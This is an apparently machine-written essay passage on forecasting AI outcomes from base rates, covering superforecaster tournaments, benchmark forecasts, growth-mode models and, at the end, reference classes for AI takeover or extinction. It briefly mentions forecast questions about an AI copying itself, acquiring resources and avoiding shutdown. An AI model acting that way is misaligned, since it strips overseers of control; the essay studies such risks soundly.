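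A heavy tail makes an average unreliable. Suppose that 90 of 100 projects finish on budget, nine overrun by 50% and one overruns by 3,000%. The average overrun is 34.5%, but without the single disaster it is 4.5%. A planner whose records missed that project would set a far smaller uplift. For a power law with α of 1 or less, the average never settles and tends to keep rising as more cases are added. The official 42% also leaves out the worst 5% of projects, which account for much of the cost of a heavy tail. That uplift is more than most single IT projects will need and far too little for the worst. It is more useful to forecast the whole distribution and plan for surviving an extreme overrun.

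### Which of the conditions hold for AI

Reference class forecasting works for roads because there are hundreds of similar cases, the outcome is measurable in money, and the errors nearly always go the same way. Some questions about AI nearly meet these conditions. A forecaster can start with the record of IT projects to estimate whether a company's AI software project will overrun, and with the many comparable construction projects to estimate what a data centre will cost.

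The arrival of AGI meets none of these conditions well. Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest starting with at least 20 to 30 past projects, while Davidson's most relevant class had eleven technologies. The lack of an agreed definition of AGI is also a bigger problem than a disputed starting budget.

Whether the errors tend to run in one direction may matter most. In Flyvbjerg's data, forecasts of road traffic were wrong by more than 20% half the time, but about as many were too high as too low. An uplift can do little for forecasts like that, even with 183 roads in the class, because it moves them all the same way. Nobody has shown which way AGI forecasts lean. Companies raising money have a motive to promise AGI early, much as a city has a motive to promise a cheap tram, but surveyed researchers have recently moved their predicted dates closer, which suggests that some earlier forecasts were too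 late.

Projects that use new technology have a small record of their own. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a study by the research institute RAND of 44 chemical plants that used new processes. On average, the plants cost more than twice their first estimates, and a year after start-up about half were producing less than 75% of their planned output. These results are a fair reason to distrust a developer's schedule for a system that nobody has built before, but they are much weaker evidence about what such a system would do once it worked.

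Flyvbjerg's concession that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes therefore applies fully to AGI, since the developers of the first AGI will have no records of earlier ones to consult. He thinks the outside view's advantage is greatest for projects that are new to their planners but use well-known technology. Edinburgh's tram was such a project, and its planners could consult the records of dozens of other cities' light railways.

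## How forecasters who rely on base rates have done on AI questions

Superforecasters became known for their accuracy on political and economic questions that resolve within months, where starting from a base rate usually helps. Since 2022, several projects have also asked them about AI, and some of those questions have now resolved. The results are more direct evidence about the forecasters' accuracy than about the value of base rates, because none of these projects compared forecasts that started from a base rate with forecasts that did not.

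### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

One of these projects was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Williams, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part, forecasting dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. (A companion summary by Hadshar reverses the two numbers in its opening lines, but its tables count 88 superforecasters on the AI questions.) Clancy (2023) writes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* that participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations.

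The institute could not pay people in 2022 for being right about human extinction by 2100, so for distant questions it used *reciprocal scoring*, in which forecasters also predicted the other participants' answers and earned more for coming close. Among both superforecasters and experts, those who predicted others best gave lower estimates of risk. This is weak support for the low estimates, because superforecasters beat experts at the task only by better predicting other superforecasters, a small social circle whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

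The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would leave 5,000 or fewer people alive by 2100. The median of the 29 AI experts who answered was 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the superforecasters' median was 2.13% and the experts' was 12%.

Months of argument barely changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when their forecasts can't be scored soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This bias may explain some of the high estimates, but it doesn't show that the low ones were right, since superforecasters' forecasts for 2100 couldn't be scored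 soon either.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gave other reasons to treat the figures as rough. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. In a separate survey of the public, asking for the odds of extinction ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage lowered estimates about a millionfold. An institute employee guessed that the question format affected tournament participants less, but had no measurement to show it.

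### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
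| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but still not well. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 8.6% gets a Brier score of 0.84 and one of 2.3% gets 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

The experts gave Olympiad gold 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so a person who had trusted the two groups equally on AI should favour the experts by 3.7 to 1 after that result. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence because it treats the outcomes as independent tests, when the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all of them. If they amount to a single test, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

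Other projects also found that forecasters underestimated AI progress. Sarma and colleagues describe a contest that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated benchmark scores by more than anyone else. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt himself and from the crowd on the public forecasting site Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that experts and superforecasters expected certain capabilities relevant to biological weapons no earlier than 2030, but research with the non-profit SecureBio indicated that AI systems already had some of them.

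The tournament's participants were too optimistic about some technologies outside AI. The superforecasters' median forecast for the price of clean hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

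### "Nothing changes" against "the trend continues"

The institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Both formulas did better than individual forecasters, including the superforecasters. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

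A forecaster can turn each formula into a base rate by asking how often quantities of a certain kind have stayed where they were, or how often trends of a certain kind have continued. For rare events, such as the use of a nuclear weapon in a given year, the two questions lead to the same answer. They lead to different answers for anything that has been rising fast, as AI benchmark scores were in 2022. Superforecasters' habit of expecting little change serves them well on short-term political questions, but it probably hurt them on the benchmarks. On carbon removal, they imagined an industry growing rapidly, and expecting little change would have served them better.

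A quantity's own history is often enough to choose between the two. If a score has jumped every year for five years, a forecast of "no change" would have been wrong each time. The Olympiad question was harder because a gold medal either happens or doesn't, so it had no trend of its own to extend. Forecasters had to find a related trend and judge how far along it a gold medal lay, which takes some knowledge of mathematics and AI. Human extinction has no such related trend. Success at extrapolating benchmark scores is therefore little evidence of good judgement about extinction risk, and in the tournament the correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks was close to zero.

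Trends in AI capabilities may also be unusually dependable. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) looks back at *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, including the progression from chatbots to agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but its predictions about politics and culture mostly didn't. Nardo argues that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI turns out, and that extending trend lines is little help in predicting them.

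### Forecasts for 2025

A survey that the newsletter AI Digest ran for 2025 makes it possible to score people who expect fast progress too. Epoch AI, which helped review the results, describes most of the 421 forecasters as junior people with some AI experience. Half of the forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
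|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
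| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. So forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress, at least one year ahead. But these forecasters had an advantage over the 2022 tournament's participants, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% shortly after the survey opened. Anyone who answered after that had much less of the rise left to predict.

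Many respondents underestimated revenue growth by extending the trend of two to three times a year, when the companies' revenue actually grew about 4.8 times. On public concern, the enthusiasts overestimated the change. Their median was off by more than one percentage point, while a forecast of "no change" would have been within about a quarter of a point. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so one year's scores could not show whose long-range view was better.

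### What the two sides disagreed about

Neither argument nor scores had settled the dispute about extinction, so the institute tried to find its source. In spring 2023 it had 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, work with 11 who feared it would. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and everyone in the worried group was a specialist. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that after eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

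Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the problem. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of cognitive work, but the two groups disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also thought it would be harder for an AI to kill everyone and that society would respond better to the danger.

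The medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group, when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a halving of the population and widespread misery. Many sceptics found even their own low figures for this century worrying.

The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides' forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether the evaluator METR, or a similar body, would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The effect is small partly because the sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, according to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters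 and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director.

The two groups reached these numbers by starting from what were in effect different sets of past cases. The sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group began with cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and others died out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. Someone can be good at forecasting without knowing which set AI belongs to. The institute recruited these 22 people because they disagreed, and it found the worried ones through its funder's staff and the effective altruism community, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about opinion in general.

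### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Events may change forecasters' minds where arguments have not. Since summer 2025, the institute has asked the same people new questions about AI roughly every month, and it has begun to repeat some of the questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, industry and elsewhere, who answer alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

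One of the first questions asked where AI would stand in 2040 on a scale the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (technology of the decade), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10 (the epoch). Each person assigned probabilities to the levels, and the institute calculated the average level they expected. This more or less meant choosing a reference class for AI and saying how sure they were.

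Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups fell by about half in nine months, whereas four months of debate in 2022 had hardly changed anything. In 2025 the superforecasters' most common first choice was the level of credit cards, and by 2026 it was that of electricity. Most individuals moved by less than one level, though, and some moved down. The averages are also crude, because they treat the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from electricity to agriculture.

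Superforecasters are no longer more cautious than experts about AGI. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means a system that outperforms nearly all professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Strictly, these are forecasts of the panel's future opinion. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its first report after a reader found an error involving another question framed this way.

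The same survey asked respondents to predict the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. The survey was open for three weeks, and before it closed METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

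In its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the panel returned to the subject of catastrophe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimate of the chance that AI causes the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity as 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had put the chance at 12% by 2100 in answer to a similar question. That was a different group of only 30 people, so the drop probably reflects who was asked at least as much as any change in expert opinion. One language model matched superforecasters on a general forecasting test in July 2026, but when the institute asked four leading models about an AI catastrophe by 2050, their estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

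The panel's clearest miss so far concerns the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics. The survey for LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), held in August and September 2025, asked experts for the chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to. They put it at 60% by 2040 and, according to a summary by Bazir, at 20% by 2030. Spread evenly over the years, the 20% gives a chance of about 4 or 5% in the first year. Live Science (September 2026), in "Why would you ruin your career?", reported that OpenAI had published an AI solution to one of the problems that month.

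A single event with a 5% chance can happen even if the forecast was good. This one is also related to the earlier misses, since MATH, the Olympiad and the prize problems all test mathematics. Together, these projects have scored little more than a dozen AI outcomes with published group forecasts, and most of those outcomes depended on how fast language models improved between 2022 and 2026. A forecaster who guessed that rate correctly would have done well on nearly all of them, even if their reasoning was poor.

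## Past general-purpose technologies and growth revolutions as comparisons for AI

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ greatly depending on whether AI is compared with electricity, a general-purpose technology, or with agriculture, one of a class of events that changed the growth rate of the whole world economy. American income per head grew by about 2% a year both before and after factories electrified. By one estimate, world output began to grow about 250 times as fast when farming replaced hunting and gathering.

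### Steam, electricity and computing

A general-purpose technology spreads through most of the economy, prompts further inventions and usually keeps improving for decades. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) lists steam, electricity and computing as earlier cases and describes AI as probably another.

All three took decades to raise measured productivity. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains came only after 1830, because the industries that first used steam were a small part of the economy. In 1987, sixteen years after the first microprocessor went on sale, the economist Robert Solow joked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, the economic historian Brad DeLong recalls that productivity surged in the late 1990s, and he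 predicts a similar delay for AI.

The economist Paul David studied electricity most closely, in a 1990 paper. The first central power station opened in 1881. According to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of his work, by 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Electric motors did not supply half of that power until about 1920.

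*On the Dynamo and Email* describes the physical cause of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine turned overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to machines packed around them. At first, owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts. The best use of electricity was to give each machine its own small motor, but that meant redesigning the factory, which owners did in large numbers only in the 1920s.

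Total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) in American manufacturing then grew about five percentage points a year faster in 1919–29 than in the previous decade. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, another summary, reports that David compared industries and linked about half of the acceleration to electric motors. The effect was large but confined to manufacturing and to one decade. The steady 2% growth of income per head in the richest countries already includes whatever steam, electricity and computing contributed.

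The usual inference is that annual growth will stay near 2% or that AI will raise it by about a percentage point. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a collection of economists' estimates, includes a typical optimistic one from 2023 by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. They estimate that if AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and those workers produce 60% of the economy's value, output rises by 18%, or about 1.7% a year over ten years. If AI also speeds up innovation enough to add a lasting percentage point to growth, output nearly doubles in 20 years instead of rising by about a third.

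This class has only three well-studied members. Economists chose them with hindsight because they turned out to matter, so the class is little help in estimating how often a promising technology disappoints. Its membership is also disputed. According to a summary of his views in UCLA Anderson Review, the economist Robert Gordon doubts that computing ranks with electricity or the internal combustion engine.

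### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), makes the fullest current case for putting AI in this class. They argue that people should expect AI to behave like earlier powerful technologies, and should stop treating it as something like a separate species. They still allow that AI may be important, since they count electricity and the internet as "normal" too.

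They divide the spread of AI into stages. Developers create a capability and then have to build products around it. Users have to learn when and how to rely on those products, and organisations and laws have to change to make full use of them. Each stage can move only so fast, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan answers the question of how soon AI will transform the economy with "Over decades".

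Rapid progress in AI models is therefore not evidence against the thesis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor tell readers not to become more sympathetic to their view when a new model disappoints, or less sympathetic when one impresses. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves, though they expect obstacles outside the systems to remain. Testing the thesis fairly requires evidence about how people use AI and about the economy.

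Some adoption data support them. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. O'Reilly gives that figure for free users and less than 7% for paying ones. In surveys by the American Medical Association, 12% of doctors in 2024 said they used AI to help with diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million.

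The first of these figures is less persuasive than it looks. Use of thinking models rose sharply in 2025, when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose a model automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as the slow work of turning models into products, but it also shows that a company can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption overnight by changing a default. Electricity companies could not do this, because their customers' factories had to be rebuilt.

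The economic data also fit the thesis so far. The journalist Derek Thompson examined them in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), and Kapoor and Narayanan report his findings in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. In May 2026, GDP growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the labour market but thinks AI's dangers are abnormal.

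These figures would look much the same if the thesis were wrong, because the AI industry is still too small to visibly move GDP, whether its eventual effect is closer to that of electricity or agriculture. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had revenue of about $30 billion a year, or roughly 0.03% of world output. If the industry's revenue grew fivefold in each of the next three years, it would reach about 3% of world output, and GDP would then be a real test of the thesis.

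AI researchers also expect a long gap between capability and use. Sarma and colleagues report a survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. That 69-year gap is longer than the lag for steam or electricity. Part of it may come from the wording, since rephrasing the same question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

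Critics object to the reference class itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a gradual impact would not show that AI belongs with earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work, and it is unclear what they would do if machines took over mental work too. Humans had to work out how to use electricity, and the lag in David's data is largely the time they needed. If AI could design and run new factories, the lag might be much shorter, although AI would still need permits, buildings and customers.

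### Hanson's growth modes

The second class goes back much further. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998, revised 2000) extended DeLong's estimates of world output back to two million BCE using population estimates, and found that three periods of steady growth could account for all 54 data points.

| Growth mode | Doubling time of world output | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
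|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | about 150 times (compared with the growth of animal brains) |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

To join two modes, Hanson used the formula

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a),

where x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes. When a is 1, the two simply add up. A large a makes the switch sudden, and an a close to 0 makes it gradual. The best fit gives 2.4 for the switch to farming, which competed with hunting for the same land, and 0.094 for the switch to industry.

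If the next mode is faster than industry by one of the three past ratios, the world economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". Much of the precision comes from the formula he used to combine the modes. When he simply added them together, he needed an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years, and industry's doubling time was 15 years. The next mode's doubling time could then be anything from 18 days to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a mailing-list post about an early version of this work, gave a range of one month to four years.

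His dates are even less certain. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of its own output as an earlier mode did, it will end in 2067, 2075 or 2120, depending on which earlier mode is used. Counting doublings of total world output instead gives 1976, 1996 or 2072, and the first two dates had already passed when he published the revision.

Hanson tested the method by fitting it to data up to 1900. The simple sum of modes predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred formula predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the arrival of industry about 40 years too late.

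The preferred formula has predicted growth since 2000 badly. Its industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, or grows nearly 12% a year, and equals the old mode in 2020. The formula gives growth of nearly 6% a year at that point, about halfway between the rates of the two modes. The world economy was growing at about half that rate.

### Roodman's curve

A smooth acceleration can also explain the record, without separate modes. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE, when about 4 million people lived on the equivalent of $400 a year each, to 2019, when output was $73.6 trillion. His idea is that a larger economy has more people and resources to devote to innovation, so it grows faster. Leaving out random shocks, the equation is

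dY/dt = aY^(1+B),

where Y is world output. The growth rate is therefore aYᴮ. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is positive, growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger, and output follows

Y = [aB(T − t)]^(−1/B),

which becomes infinite at time T. Roodman's projected figures imply a B of about 0.56, so an economy ten times as large grows about 3.6 times as fast.

Roodman gives a simple example of why theory leads to this. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, factories and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output is 4. In the next generation the economy can add four units of each input, bringing each to 6 and output to 6 × 6 = 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.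 Growth speeds up because of technology, since everyone can use an idea at once, while a machine can be in only one factory.

He then added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and lucky inventions, and ran the model forward 10,000 times. Nearly every run reached infinite output, with a median year of 2047, plus or minus 16 years. Output can't be infinite, and Roodman doesn't predict that it will be. He concludes that some kind of economic explosion is likely if the long-run pattern continues, and that AI is the most plausible cause. He also concludes that the world economy is less stable than its recent record suggests.

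The model fits most of the past 12,000 years well but not the last 200. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90% of the model's simulations from earlier data, so the Industrial Revolution looks like a real break from the earlier pattern. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts, and the gap is widening. The model's smooth curve reaches infinite output in 2047. Near that date, its annual growth rate is about 1.8 divided by the number of years left, which gives 8 or 9% for 2026. Actual growth is about 3%, and seven years at that rate since 2019 would push the date back to about 2051.

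In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), a new version of his technical paper, Roodman calls this an outside view. Strictly speaking, it is a trend extrapolation, but similar curves form a small reference class. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, apparently as a joke, fitted a curve to world population that became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The curve has plainly failed, since population growth has halved from its peak in 1968. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola for world output became infinite in 2004, though he rejected it because it fitted the data poorly. These two failures are discouraging, though two cases are weak evidence.

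### Davidson's explanation of the steady century

Growth in rich countries stopped accelerating more than a century ago, which needs explaining if growth speeds up as economies get bigger. Davidson's 2021 report attributes the change to falling fertility. For most of history, new ideas increased the food supply, which allowed the population to grow, and a larger population produced more ideas. Around 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output then raised incomes but not population, which broke the loop. Models based on the loop therefore predict that growth would stop accelerating soon afterwards, as it did.

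The effect of AI in these models depends on returns to scale. Suppose output depends only on things that people can build with output, such as machines, and call their quantity K:

Y = K^α, dK/dt = sY,

where s is the share of output invested. K then grows at the rate sK^(α−1). If α is below 1, growth slows as K rises, because each new machine adds less than the last. If α is above 1, growth accelerates. With a limited number of workers, α is below 1, since a billion more laptops are of little use if nobody is free to operate them. AI systems that could do the work themselves would count as part of K. Together with the better technology they invent, they could push α above 1. The loop would run again, with AI systems in place of people.

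Davidson (2021) calls economic growth of 30% a year explosive. At that rate, the electrification of Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a summary of the research, he puts the chance of explosive growth this century at 10% or more. This estimate combines a chance of over 30% that human-level AI arrives early enough with a chance of over a third that it then leads to explosive growth. He also gives at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the economy will take about 50 years to double, because population growth is slowing and new ideas are getting harder to find, so the steady 2% trend may end even without AI.

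Most economists would find 10% high. Open Philanthropy's full report discusses a survey in which every respondent thought it 90% likely that income per head would grow by an average of less than 5% a year until 2100. The respondents were shown growth rates for the twentieth century only and were not asked about AI.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that there are too few cases. Hanson's data contain two changes of growth mode, or three if the growth of animal brains counts as a mode. The usual reply is that a few cases are enough to reject the claim that growth never speeds up. That is fair, but it doesn't establish how likely another change is, and any estimate depends on what counts as a trial. Two changes in two million years imply a chance of about 0.01% in a century. Two changes in the roughly 12,000 years since farming began imply a chance of nearly 2%. Hanson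 measures time in doublings of world output, of which there have been about 26, or 13 per change. A century of 3% growth contains more than four doublings, so the chance is about 28%. Measuring by doublings makes sense if a bigger economy has more opportunities to discover a faster way to grow, which is the point in dispute.

The data are also unreliable. Nobody recorded output in 5000 BCE, so researchers multiply a guess about population by a subsistence income. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures Roodman and others use, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often". Davidson admits that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500. In that case, growth rose in one slow step around the Industrial Revolution, and perhaps in another when farming began, rather than accelerating over the whole period. The researcher Ben Garfinkel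 prefers this view. In the comments on his *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, someone who appears to be Roodman concedes that the data may be too poor for sophisticated mathematics to improve on ordinary argument.

Davidson has one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on ancient growth rates. The economist Michael Kremer took five regions that had been isolated from one another and ranked them by their likely population in 10,000 BCE, then by their technology in 1500. The two rankings were identical, which fits the theory that more people have more ideas. The chance of such a match by luck is 1 in 120. But Eurasia, for example, also had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which could explain part of the ranking.

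Davidson's best answer is to the third objection, that growth in rich countries has been steady for more than a century. But if the loop has been broken since 1880, as he argues, the long record cannot by itself predict an explosion, and he says so. The forecast then depends on the causal claim that AI will be able to replace human workers almost completely, including in research.

Critics also argue that something other than labour will run short. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy could use up, the explosion in his model turned into a collapse. He hopes this is unrealistic, since people in the model can't change how they use resources in response. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that physical limits are unlikely to stop growth early because present resource use is far below them. It puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this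 century at about even. The more serious limit may be tasks that need humans. If AI automates 90% of research but people must do the rest, the speed of those people limits the speed of research. Narayanan and Kapoor also make this objection, since they expect AI to be slowed by approvals, habits and institutions, which all depend on humans.

People who agree about when capable AI will arrive can still disagree about growth. Karger and Kuusela (2026) found in a survey that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they expected different economic effects from highly capable AI, and much less because they expected different rates of AI progress.

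### Telling the two apart

The table compares the predictions. The first row shows the dates if AI follows the lags of computing, electricity and steam, counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022. Counting from an earlier breakthrough would make the dates earlier.

| Comparison | Growth implied | Timing implied |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | About 2% a year per head in rich countries, perhaps 3% | Measured gains between the late 2040s and the early 2080s |
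| Hanson's modes, added together | Output doubles every 18 days to 4 years | 2032, 2066 or 2162 (a fourth date, 1963, has passed) |
| Hanson's modes, preferred formula | Output doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 2067, 2075 or 2120 |
| Roodman's curve | Ever faster, passing 30% a year around 2043 | Infinite output in 2047, give or take 16 years |
| Davidson's feedback loop | 30% a year or more | At least a 10% chance by 2100 |

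Estimates based on different growth revolutions differ by a factor of about 160 for the next doubling time and by more than a century for the date. They vary too much to support a forecast, but past revolutions can be used to counter the claim that faster growth would be unprecedented. *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* recommends using Roodman's model this way and warns against using it to predict when transformative AI will arrive. General-purpose technologies give a narrower range and better data. They are the better guide while AI needs people to put it to use, which will probably be the case for at least the next few years.

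World GDP will be slow to show which reference class is right. In Hanson's illustration of a future transition, the new mode at first raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in a year, too little for any statistical office to detect. The next year the rise is 6%, for instance from 3% to 3.2% growth, which is the first change anyone could notice. Six years later the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

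It makes more sense to watch the industries that AI would have to transform first. Hanson expects a new growth mode to exist as a small, fast-growing sector long before it dominates, but notes that most fast-growing sectors slow down when they run into the limits of the wider economy. Rapid growth in AI revenue is therefore weak evidence of a growth revolution while the industry is small. The evidence would be much stronger if AI companies and chip factories kept growing by 30% a year or more, without hiring many more people, after they made up several per cent of world output. Sarma and colleagues suggest two earlier signs that forecasts of slow change need revising: AI systems completing several-week software projects without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

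It would support the electricity comparison if AI systems could do most office work but firms took ten years to reorganise around them, while productivity growth rose by about a percentage point and employment held up. If AI remains unable to do that work, slow growth won't settle whether the comparison is right, because Davidson's loop also predicts steady growth until AI can replace people.

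## Comparisons used to estimate the risk of AI takeover or human extinction

Past technologies and growth revolutions are little help in estimating how likely AI is to escape human control or wipe out humanity, so a base rate for those outcomes has to come from other comparisons. The fullest attempt to find one is Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), which collects six reference classes, with cases as different as the extinction of mammoths and car recalls. For each class, it estimates the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction, the share of humanity's resources that the AI would come to control, or both.

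The table shows his figures for the first fifty years. He weighted both kinds of average by how relevant each estimate seemed to him.

| Reference class | What the figures measure | Range | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species displaced by a more capable one | Extinction | 0–67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
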